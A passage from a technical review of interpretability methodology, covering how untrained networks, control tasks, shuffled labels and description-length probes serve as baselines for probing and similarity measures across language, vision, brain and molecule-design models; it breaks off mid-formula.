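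Bleher applied this to tiny networks that sort points into the four quadrants of a plane. In networks with hand-set weights, the complexes reflected the intended computation and had at most 23 of these shapes. The complexes of trained networks had up to 365, and some reached dimension four. But random networks produced complexes of similar size, and 3 of the 24 also reached dimension four. For one architecture, 5 of 12 random complexes were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant. Bleher concludes that size and dimension do not show learning. Which neurons are linked may still be informative, as it was in the handmade networks.

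Comparisons between language models and brains have a similar problem. Researchers record brain activity while people read or listen, then fit a regression that predicts the recordings from a model's activations on the same text. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on data not used to fit the regression. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 copies of GPT-2's smallest architecture, five on simple English stories and twenty on different kinds of computer code. The table compares their average scores with those of three untrained copies.

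| Brain recordings | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira-243 (reading passages) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024 (reading single sentences) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 (listening to stories) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 (reading word by word) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

The untrained networks scored above zero because, as with the random BERT, random weights preserve information about the words and their positions. Training on code raised the scores by almost nothing, so a positive score for a code model is not evidence that learning to program makes a network more like a brain. On the first two sets of recordings, models trained on English scored higher than models trained on code. Every English model also scored higher than every untrained network on those recordings, but with only three untrained networks, this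 difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Parra also compared models and brains without fitting a regression, by testing whether sentences that produce dissimilar brain activity also produce dissimilar activations in the model. On Pereira-243, the correlation peaked at 0.14 for English models and did not exceed 0.07 for code models, about the level of models with random weights. On a second set of sentences from the same study, however, a model trained on machine code scored highest. The advantage of English training therefore depends on the recordings and the measure.

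In vision, how much training improves a network's predictions of brain responses depends on the brain area. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) used 32 image networks to predict responses in the visual cortex. Training made little difference to predictions for V1, the first cortical stage of visual processing, but clearly improved them for three later areas.

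### Similarity scores between networks

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two networks arrange the same inputs in a similar way. If X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly enlarging one set of activations doesn't change it. Subtracting the averages also removes the shared offset that causes the cone effect.

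Similarities between inputs can make even random networks look alike. Two pictures of a blue sky, for example, can stay close together in any network. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of two ResNets scrambled with random noise. Their similarity, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained ResNet and its fine-tuned version. After the team used regression to remove what the similarities between the pictures could explain, the scores were 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. This example used only 20 pictures, but in a larger test the correction also helped distinguish the early layers of trained networks from those of random ones.

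Whether trained networks are more alike than random ones depends on the comparison. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. They conclude that much of the similarity between trained models comes from their architecture. In Parra's experiment, models trained on the same English stories scored 0.90 with one another in the later layers, and untrained copies scored 0.67. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) found 30 to 100 times higher alignment between trained encoders than between random ones. Usama and Chang compared models from different developers, whereas Parra's models shared an architecture and a training text. Usama and Chang's lower score for trained models also doesn't show where the remaining similarity comes from, because training may have removed much of the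 initial similarity and created new similarity.

Linear CKA also depends on the size of the networks. For two sets of unrelated random numbers, with d entries for each of n inputs, it is about d/(n + d), so 1,024 inputs with 1,024 entries each give about 0.5. Real activations usually vary in fewer directions, which lowers this baseline, but it still tends to be higher for wider networks. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers from two networks also favors deeper networks, because they have more pairs to compare.

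Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects with a permutation null. They shuffle which input in one network corresponds to which input in the other, using the same shuffle for every layer, and recompute the best match. Repeating this many times shows what the method reports when there is no correspondence. If τ is the score that only 5% of the results exceed, the calibrated score is

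(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed score of 0.6 with τ = 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues used this calibration to re-examine the Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that more capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some process images and others text. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 when similarity was measured by how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours the two networks share. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close together but not on their overall arrangement.

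*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the second part. The researchers connected all the inputs in each network with the shortest possible set of links (a minimum spanning tree) and counted the links that two networks shared. This agreement also rose with ability after calibration, but the rise flattened as they required link lengths to match more closely. They conclude that networks agree on relations between inputs at local and global scales, and much less on distances. However, the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so it is not a purely global measure.

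A permutation null cannot replace an untrained control. Shuffling destroys every correspondence between the inputs, including any that random networks would preserve, so two untrained networks that receive the same pictures could get a high calibrated score. Calibration rules out scores that come from width or from searching many layers, but attributing the remainder to training also requires a comparison with random networks.

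Shuffling is particularly useful when researchers train a model to increase its similarity score. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) describes a language model whose CKA with brain recordings rose from 0.095 to 0.337 after it was trained to match them. Training it to match recordings shuffled between sentences, or random noise, also produced a score of about 0.31. Most of the apparent match to the brain therefore did not depend on the brain's response to each sentence.

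### What a match with an untrained network implies

If a measurement gives the same value for a trained and an untrained network, that value is not evidence of learning. The two networks can still arrange their inputs in completely different ways, even if they have the same average cosine similarity or complexes of the same size. A high CKA between a trained network and its own initialization is stronger evidence that the inputs are arranged similarly. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) found CKA values of nearly 1 for the first layer of a ResNet, which suggests that training hardly changed the broad arrangement of inputs there. But CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so a small change that matters for the task could leave it almost unchanged.

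In their vision study, Canatar and colleagues separated how widely a network's activations spread over different directions from how well those directions correspond to the brain's responses. The advantage of trained networks came from the second. Measuring spread alone could therefore give the same result for two networks when only one had gained from training.

Untrained networks often match trained ones only partly, and the untrained value then works better as a baseline than as a pass-or-fail test. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a measure of alignment between subspaces that stays high when models receive noise. The measure was 0.963 with trained weights and 0.615 with random weights in one model, and 0.745 and 0.669 in another. The paper concludes that the high alignment comes from the trained weights and is not a generic property of the architecture.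 The figures support this only for the increase over random weights, which in the second model is about a tenth of the trained value.

A mismatch also needs careful interpretation, because the scale of the numbers inside a network can change its geometry. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is nearly symmetric for inputs close to zero. In the untrained networks studied by Li and colleagues, the inputs to GELU had a standard deviation of about 0.55 with normalisation and 0.011 without it. Only the larger inputs were far enough from zero for GELU's asymmetry to create a cone. Training could similarly widen or narrow a cone just by changing the size of the weights. Researchers can test for this with a re-randomised network.

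## Probes trained on untrained networks

A probe tests a network's activations for a particular property, such as a word's part of speech or a molecule's weight, whereas measures such as average cosine similarity describe the activations as a whole. Probes can succeed on untrained networks, as they did on the random BERT, and sometimes score almost as well there as on trained ones. The simplest reason is that a linear probe can undo the scrambling done by a random layer.

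### Undoing a random layer

Suppose that a property y is a weighted sum of the inputs, y = wx, where x is a column of numbers and w is a row of weights. A layer with random weights R computes h = Rx. If R has full column rank, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others, it has a pseudo-inverse R⁺ = (RᵀR)⁻¹Rᵀ, and R⁺R is the identity matrix. A probe with the weights wR⁺ therefore outputs

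wR⁺h = wR⁺Rx = wx = y.

The probe recovers the property exactly, even though the layer has learned nothing. For example, if a layer turns x₁ and x₂ into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the probe can recover x₁ by adding the two outputs and halving the result. Researchers don't need to know the layer's weights, R, because fitting the probe to labelled examples finds suitable probe weights.

A random weight matrix almost certainly has full column rank if the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs. A narrower layer can still preserve much of the variation in its inputs, since real inputs tend to vary in far fewer directions than they have entries. If inputs with 1,000 entries vary in only 50 directions, a random layer with 100 outputs can preserve all of that variation.

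If y is not a weighted sum of the inputs, a linear layer cannot help, but random nonlinear units can. For example, if two inputs are each 1 or −1, and y is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ, no weighted sum of the inputs gives y. But ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) equals 2 when they match and 0 when they differ, so subtracting 1 gives y. A random layer is unlikely to contain exactly these two units, but if it has enough units, some weighted sum of them will also give y.

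*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) states a general version of this result. For a broad class of smooth properties, adding enough random nonlinear units makes the error of the best linear probe arbitrarily small. In a simulation, a fixed random function turned two hidden coordinates into 256 numbers, which were then fed to an untrained two-layer network. Once the network had about 100 outputs, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly.

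Random weights also mix information between words. Attention in an untrained transformer is nearly uniform, so a probe at one position can pick up traces of earlier tokens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. The squared distance between the two vectors is a very smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. The proof constructs one setting of the weights that separates the prompts, which rules out the first case. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same vector, and this remains true after training by gradient descent.

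The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and a smooth activation function such as GELU. It guarantees only that the vectors differ. The difference may be tiny, or too complicated for any practical probe to use.

### Untrained language encoders in 2018 and 2019

Before transformers became standard, many language models were LSTMs, which update an internal state after reading each word of a sentence. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested what such networks preserve. They turned each sentence into a single vector and trained probes on ten tasks, with 100,000 sentences per task. They also tested networks with random weights, although these still received pretrained word vectors as input.

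One of the networks was an LSTM that reads in both directions and keeps the highest value each unit reaches. Without training, its accuracy on identifying the tense of the main verb was 89.2%, compared with 89.5% after training on English-to-French translation. Averaging the word vectors gave 89.1%. The tense can usually be predicted from the words alone because in 95% of the test sentences, most verbs have the same tense as the main verb. Training helped more with sentence structure, raising accuracy from 71.8% to 81.9% on identifying a sentence's main constituents. But it reduced accuracy from 88.8% to 58.3% on identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained.

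Conneau and colleagues concluded that the LSTM architecture has built-in tendencies that suit sentences. For example, a random LSTM can record word order. It multiplies its state by the same random matrix at every step, so the trace a word leaves depends on how far back it was.

They were more puzzled by a task in which the probe had to detect whether someone had replaced a noun or verb with another. The untrained LSTM reached 73.3%, and none of the trained versions exceeded 73.6%. In a later experiment, an untrained LSTM scored only 49.7%, about the level of guessing. That experiment used different word vectors and a larger network, so it was not an exact replication, but the earlier high score may come from some detail of the original set-up.

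Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, also randomised the word vectors. They tested probes on part-of-speech tagging and supertagging, which assigns each word one of 1,327 tags describing its grammatical role in detail. The table compares an untrained LSTM with a pair of LSTM language models, one forward and one backward, trained on 63 million sentences. The baseline gives each word its most frequent tag.

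| Task and share of labels used | Baseline | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all labels | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags, all labels | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3% | 61.5% | 83.9% |

When the probe was trained on all the labels, from about 50,000 sentences, the untrained network was only 3 points behind on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. With 1% of the labels, it was about 20 points behind on both and no better than the baseline. Zhang and Bowman suggested that a probe with plenty of labels can memorise combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. They tested this by training probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the untrained LSTMs beat every trained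 one.

This result supports the conclusion that the trained networks had learned syntax. If they tagged better because they preserved the neighbouring words, they should also have been better at identifying those words. Random word vectors also explain why a probe needs labels. The vectors for "cat" and "dog" have nothing in common, so the probe has to learn from separate examples that both words are nouns.

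Part-of-speech information was easier to extract from the first LSTM layer than from the second in both the untrained networks and most of the trained ones. Zhang and Bowman therefore attribute this pattern to the architecture.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested random encoders on ten practical tasks, including sentiment, question type and paraphrase detection. They used pretrained word vectors and trained only a simple classifier on top. The best random encoder for each task scored, on average, 1.7 points below InferSent, which had learned from labelled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points below SkipThought, which took about a month to train. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SkipThought because it used older word vectors.

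They concluded that most of the power of these systems came from the word vectors. They recommended comparing any trained encoder with a random one of the same size, because a larger vector alone helps the classifier. When classifying questions by type, averaging 300-entry word vectors gave 81.5%, while randomly projecting them to 4,096 entries gave 88.8%. The trained encoders kept an advantage on tasks that depend on word order. For example, SkipThought scored 68.9% at detecting whether two clauses had been swapped, and the best random encoder scored 63.1%.

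### The molecule-design network

A study of the drug-design network SynFlowNet shows how completely an untrained control can change the interpretation of a probe. SynFlowNet builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients using known chemical reactions. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) studied a version whose training rewarded drug-likeness, a standard score that combines several properties of a molecule. They trained linear probes to predict eleven chemical properties from the network's 256-entry vectors for 32,054 molecules.

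The probe for drug-likeness reached an R² of 0.586, meaning that its predictions captured about 59% of the variation. The probe for molecular size reached 0.996, and the probe for halogen atoms almost perfectly separated molecules that contain them from those that don't. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, so memorisation could not explain the scores. A probe that used simple chemical descriptors without any network reached 0.612 for drug-likeness.

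The team then built the same architecture with random weights, ran the same molecules through it and trained the same probes. The untrained network scored 0.581 for drug-likeness. This differed from the trained network's score by 0.005, less than the variation of about 0.016 between runs of the probe. Training the network helped most for flexibility, where it raised the score by 0.036. The untrained network scored slightly better for molecular size and weight.

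All eleven properties follow directly from the molecule's atoms and bonds, which the network receives as input, so the scores show that the architecture preserves this information. Training changed the network, since only the trained version can generate drug-like molecules, but these probes could not detect what it had learned.

As a result, A S and colleagues no longer treat high probe scores as evidence of learned chemical knowledge, or claim that the network's vectors contain chemistry beyond the simple descriptors. The trained network did overtake the descriptors at predicting drug-likeness in a harder test, in which the training and test molecules had no core structures in common. The descriptor score fell to 0.568, while the trained network's score hardly changed. The team did not run the untrained network on this test, but warns that the trained network's advantage there may also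 come from the architecture.

They also drop some claims for other reasons. No experiment tested whether the network reasons about how a molecule's structure affects its activity, so they do not claim that it does. They never generated new molecules after changing the features they found, so they do not claim that anyone can steer the network through those features.

A similar control gave a more mixed result for detector data from nuclear physics. In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026), probes on random networks already did much better than a naive classifier. Training improved both architectures, but one much more than the other, so the untrained baseline has to be measured for each architecture.

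### Building the random comparison

A S and colleagues used only one random network. This is enough to show that an untrained network can match the trained one, but it could not establish that a small advantage comes from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a test with many random copies:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies).

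The smallest possible p-value is 0.5 with one random copy and 0.0099 with the 100 copies used in the paper. The paper's experiment on word classes tested every layer against such copies, and only the middle layers of BERT did significantly better.

Researchers also have to choose values that a network would normally compute from data during training. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales each unit using averages collected during training, which an untrained network does not have. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) reports that this choice can determine whether trained or untrained networks better predict responses in the early visual cortex. Untrained networks that kept uncalibrated averages scored below trained ones throughout the main analysis.

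### How much of its input a layer preserves

Training also tends to make image networks lose some details of their input, as it did with Zhang and Bowman's LSTMs. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a layer's input from its output in convolutional networks, which apply the same filters to many small patches of an image. At each layer, they collected patches from 40,000 images, passed them through the layer and fitted the decoder. They then replaced that layer's weights with random ones and repeated the measurement on the same patches.

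In 10 of 13 networks, the average R² was lower with trained weights than with random ones. The differences ranged from 0.103 lower in AlexNet to 0.039 higher in a ResNet18. In three of those ten networks, the difference was less than 0.01, which the team regards as too small to separate from the effect of the decoder.

A large random layer with more outputs than inputs is nearly invertible because it does not flatten any direction of its input. Its weight matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Vᵀ rotates the input, Σ stretches each direction by an amount called a singular value, and U rotates the result into the output space. With m outputs and n inputs, the singular values lie roughly between 1 − √(n/m) and 1 + √(n/m), after suitable scaling. If there are four times as many outputs as inputs, they run from about 0.5 to 1.5. Spiridonov and colleagues found that replacing the random weights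 with exactly perpendicular ones typically changed R² by only about 0.01.

A layer loses information, whatever its weights, if it has too few outputs for the number of directions in which the patches vary. Four layers of a ResNet50 had the same shape, but their recovery ranged from 0.38 to 0.85 and was highest where the patches varied in the fewest directions.

Training can make a layer stretch some directions much more than others. To test whether this explains the lower recovery, the team gave random layers the spectrum of the trained weights while keeping their directions random. This lowered average recovery in all 13 networks, by 0.001 to 0.039. A linear decoder can undo any stretching except a complete flattening, so the effect must involve the nonlinear function applied after the weights. That function's distortion probably obscures directions that barely change the units' values.

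The spectrum explains only part of the gap. Before looking at the results, the team decided that a property would count as explaining the gap if copying it removed at least half of the squared difference across layers. Copying the spectrum fell short of this in every network, removing at most 36%, in VGG16. Copying how often each unit is active removed 87% of the gap in AlexNet and 79% in SqueezeNet, but no single property explained the gap in all the networks.

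Copying the trained directions instead of the spectrum raised recovery in 11 of the 13 networks, probably because trained filters often follow directions in which the patches vary strongly. In ResNet50, this change raised recovery by 0.035, while copying the spectrum lowered it by 0.021 and copying the activity levels by 0.022. The overall difference between trained and random weights was only 0.003, so nearly equal scores can result from larger changes that largely cancel out.

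The random layers also helped locate the source of a difference between networks. Recovery was on average 0.124 lower in a VGG16 trained to distinguish 100 kinds of object than in one trained to distinguish 10. When the measured layer had random weights, the difference was 0.123, so it must come from the patches that reach each layer. Those patches have already passed through trained layers, so this experiment does not show what a completely untrained network would preserve.

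### Equal accuracy and ease of extraction

Defenders of probing can reply that accuracy alone misses much of what training does. A network computes its activations from the input, so they cannot contain more information about a property than the input does. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a transformer, trained or not, almost surely preserves all of that information, so training can only change how easily a probe can extract it. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently powerful probe can recover anything computable from the input, so the probe's accuracy means little without a stated control.

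Zhang and Bowman's experiment with fewer labels is one way to measure ease of extraction. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a more general method, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020. It measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in batches, and both sides retrain the probe after each batch. A label takes one bit to send if the probe assigns it a probability of 50%, but only about 0.01 bits if the probe assigns it 99%. If the property is easy to extract, the probe soon becomes accurate, so the total number of bits is small.

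Two networks can therefore have the same final accuracy but very different totals. In the molecule study, the probes were trained on about 25,000 molecules. The trained network might still have an advantage if the probes were trained on only 100.

Limiting a probe to a few entries of the activation vector can also reveal a difference between trained and untrained networks, because a random projection spreads a property over many entries. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for readable features in the individual dimensions of language models. Three trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and their untrained copies scored between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the untrained copies' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that the random projections preserved.

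Kutluozen and colleagues propose reversing the probe, so that it predicts the activations from the property. The R² then measures how much of the variation in the activations is a linear function of the property. In their simulation, an ordinary probe recovered the two coordinates almost perfectly from networks with 1,024 outputs, whether or not they were trained. The reversed probe's R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network and 0.78 for a trained one. It reached 0.99 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

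This was a favourable case because the researchers had trained the networks specifically to output those two coordinates. A language model has to represent thousands of properties, so each can account for only a small part of its activations. A low reverse score therefore does not show that a network failed to learn a property. The method also misses properties that the activations represent along a curve.

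### Whether the network uses the information

Even if a probe predicts a property much better from a trained network than from an untrained one, that does not show that the trained network uses the property. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe after the network has finished training, and that the probe's score does not depend on the network's own output. He describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained networks on data where every example had the same value of a linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still predict it from the networks' activations.

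Conversely, a network may rely on information that its architecture preserves without training. SynFlowNet could use a molecule's size when deciding whether to add another part, even though a probe can predict size equally well from the trained network and its untrained copy. To test this, researchers would have to change the size information inside the trained network and see whether its decisions change.

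## Random labels and input-only baselines for probes

An untrained control replaces the trained network with an untrained one and keeps the probing task. Researchers can also keep the trained network and replace the labels, the direction the probe reads, or the activations it receives. Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise. A classifier trained only on the input, such as the letters of a place name, shows how much of the probe's score can be achieved without the network.

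### Control tasks and selectivity

Part-of-speech tagging is easy to memorise, because most words nearly always have the same tag. A probe that can recognise individual words from a network's activations can do well by storing a tag for each. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how well probes can memorise in this way. Hewitt and Liang built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed tag, chosen at random from the usual 45. If "cat" got the tag for past-tense verbs, every "cat" in the text had that label. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to identify each word and remember its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that are missing from the training text.

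Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers on top of its word embeddings. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was 0.1 points better at tagging but 21.6 points better at memorising, so we learn nothing new about ELMo from its higher tagging score.

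Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered tagging accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it did not help here. A simple probe can also miss information. On the task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% and the simplest probe 89.0%. The extra three points could reflect syntax that the simplest probe cannot detect. They could also come from memorisation, because the larger probe scored 93.0% on the control version, in which each word always pointed to itself, the first word or the last.

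The table shows the linear probe's part-of-speech tagging results on three sets of activations. The untrained network kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, so the comparison measures only what training added to the layers above them.

| Activations | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's embeddings | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
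| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

ELMo's second layer beat the untrained network by only 0.3 points in accuracy, but by 10.8 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied on recognising words. They reason that because words were harder to recognise from the second layer, the probe there must have found parts of speech encoded in some other form. This is plausible, but nearly all of the gain in selectivity comes from lower accuracy on the control task, which can happen just because a layer retains less information about word identity. The second-layer probe also still scored 65% on the control task, so it could recognise many words.

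### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe can be too good. They define the goal of probing as measuring the mutual information between a tag T and a representation R:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag T, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. A probe's expected loss on new text (its cross-entropy) cannot be lower than H(T|R), so H(T) minus the loss is a lower bound on the information R carries about T. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound. Researchers should therefore use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the representation encodes the structure" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy.

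For the same reason, mutual information is useless as evidence of learning, because a transformer almost surely preserves all the information in its input, trained or not. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT's vectors contain only as much information about the tags as the sentence itself does, and say the field needs a formal definition of how easy it is to extract information.

They also propose a control function c, which replaces the representation R instead of the labels T, and define the gain as I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)). Their control functions keep the identity of each word and discard its context. For part-of-speech tagging, BERT's estimated information was higher than the control's in only five of eleven languages. For labelling the grammatical relation between two words, it was higher in every language tested, but by at most 12%. They conclude that tagging is a poor test because few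 words are ambiguous. In their view, the gain measures how much context matters for the task and is weak evidence about BERT.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the dichotomy by writing the probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL.

KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best predictions that R allows, so a low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that fits well. Pimentel and colleagues are right that, for a single representation, a better fit only brings the estimate closer to the truth, because KL is never negative. But if the same probe has a lower loss on one network than on another, the first network's representation may contain more information, or the probe may fit it better.

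Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, but in Hewitt and Liang's control task each word has a fixed label, so identifying the word from its vector also gives its label. The experiments also give little support for equivalence. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because measuring the same control by accuracy and by loss gave correlations just as low. With correlations this low, selectivity and gain would often select different probes.

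### Control tasks on a random network

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks so that only the probe could learn them. If they succeeded, control accuracy should be about the same whichever network the probe reads. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which puts 200 trainable vectors in front of the text and takes the tag from GPT-2's next-token prediction.

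| Method | Real tags, trained | Control task, trained | Real tags, random | Control task, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods, so it depends on the network as well as the probe. To memorise a word's tag, a probe first has to recognise the word, and some activations make that easier than others. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, however, the untrained network had the higher control accuracy. One likely reason is that their untrained network kept its trained word embeddings, while the random GPT-2 had random ones.

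Prompting also ranks differently under the two kinds of control. On the trained network, it has the lowest selectivity (19.8) and logistic regression has the highest (40.8). On the random network, prompting scores barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns least on its own. Li and colleagues prefer the random-network control, but they also suggest that noise in a random network may hinder the training of the prompt. In that case, the low score would reflect failed training and wouldn't show that prompting learns little on its own.

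Selectivity is safest for choosing between probes on the same activations. When it is used to compare layers or networks, it also reflects differences in how easily a probe can recognise words.

### The cost of a probe in bits

Description-length probing measures ease of extraction by the number of bits needed to send the labels. Besides the version that retrains the probe on growing batches of labels, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use one that charges for the probe itself:

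bits = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)].

The sender and receiver agree on a distribution α over the probe's weights before training, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and the second is the number needed to send the labels y with its help. Training minimises the total, so it removes units that add more bits to the first term than they save in the second.

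On ELMo's word embeddings, a large probe scored 96.3% on the control task and 93.7% on the real tags. This makes sense because an embedding identifies the word but contains nothing about its context. Encoding the control labels still took 267 kilobits, compared with 163 for the real ones. On the first LSTM layer, accuracy was 91.9% on the control task and 97.5% on the real one. The difference in bits was much larger, with 470 kilobits for the control labels and 85 for the real ones, or about half a bit per word compared with 0.09. The trained probes kept 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer for real tags and 137 to 481 for random tags.

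Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the embedding layer. In eight of them, accuracy was no higher on the real task than on the random labels, but the real tags took fewer bits to encode in all ten.

The method also separates trained from untrained networks when their accuracies are fairly close. For part-of-speech tags, a probe scored 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the embeddings, but sending the labels in batches took 192 kilobits with ELMo and 294 with the random version. The random version took fewer bits in one result, for deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. It took 54.3 kilobits, against 56.8 for ELMo's second layer, when the count included the bits for the probe. When the labels were sent in batches, ELMo took 55 kilobits and the random version took 65. The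 number of bits also depends on the type of probe, and on α where the count includes the probe, so it means little without a control.

### Shuffled labels and random directions

Many studies use a simpler control, shuffling the labels among the examples. In a control task, the same word always has the same tag, so a probe can learn a rule that carries over to new sentences, but shuffled labels follow no rule. With two equally common labels, accuracy on new examples will be about 50% whatever the activations contain. Beating this control only shows that something in the activations predicts the true labels. The probes on the molecule-design network SynFlowNet beat it easily, but probes on an untrained copy scored just as well.

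In *CARD*, Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) showed vision-language models a small grid world in which agents open gates for one another. They trained probes, with either true or shuffled labels, to tell statements that matched an agent's view of events from their negations. Across three models and three types of statement, including statements about belief, accuracy was 91.6% to 100% with true labels and 47.4% to 52.0% with shuffled ones. They infer that the probes do not exploit superficial structure, but a probe that detected only a telltale phrase would produce the same gap.

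When an agent could not see an event, the matching statement contained an extra clause about the agent's ignorance, but its negation did not. The two statements also came with different views of the scene. As a separate lexical control, Majumdar and colleagues retrained the probes with the same view for both statements and without the extra clause. The best accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original. A probe that could use only the clause scored near chance.

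This rules out the clause and the view as explanations, which shuffling could not do. The remaining difference between a statement and its negation is in their wording. A classifier trained on the words alone would show how accurate a probe could be using only that difference.

Random directions are a similarly weak control. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested whether a direction in the activations of six language models separates benchmark questions from ordinary conversations. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a random prompt of one kind scores higher than a random prompt of the other. The chosen direction's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at each model's best layer, while random directions averaged about 0.5 at every layer.

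Random directions have an average AUROC of 0.5 by symmetry, because a direction and its reverse are equally likely, and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. The average would be 0.5 even if some direction separated the prompts perfectly. The spread around the average is more informative, and it was narrow, so few directions separate these prompts well. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, including one that tracks the length or topic of a prompt. The control therefore cannot show that the chosen direction tracks evaluation. A harder test would compare it with directions built in the same way from unrelated pairs of prompts.

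### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Researchers can test a superficial explanation directly by measuring how well simple properties of the input predict the label. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from a chosen set of simple inputs, O. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, I. For a numerical target T,

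floor = 1 − E[Var(T|O)] / Var(T),

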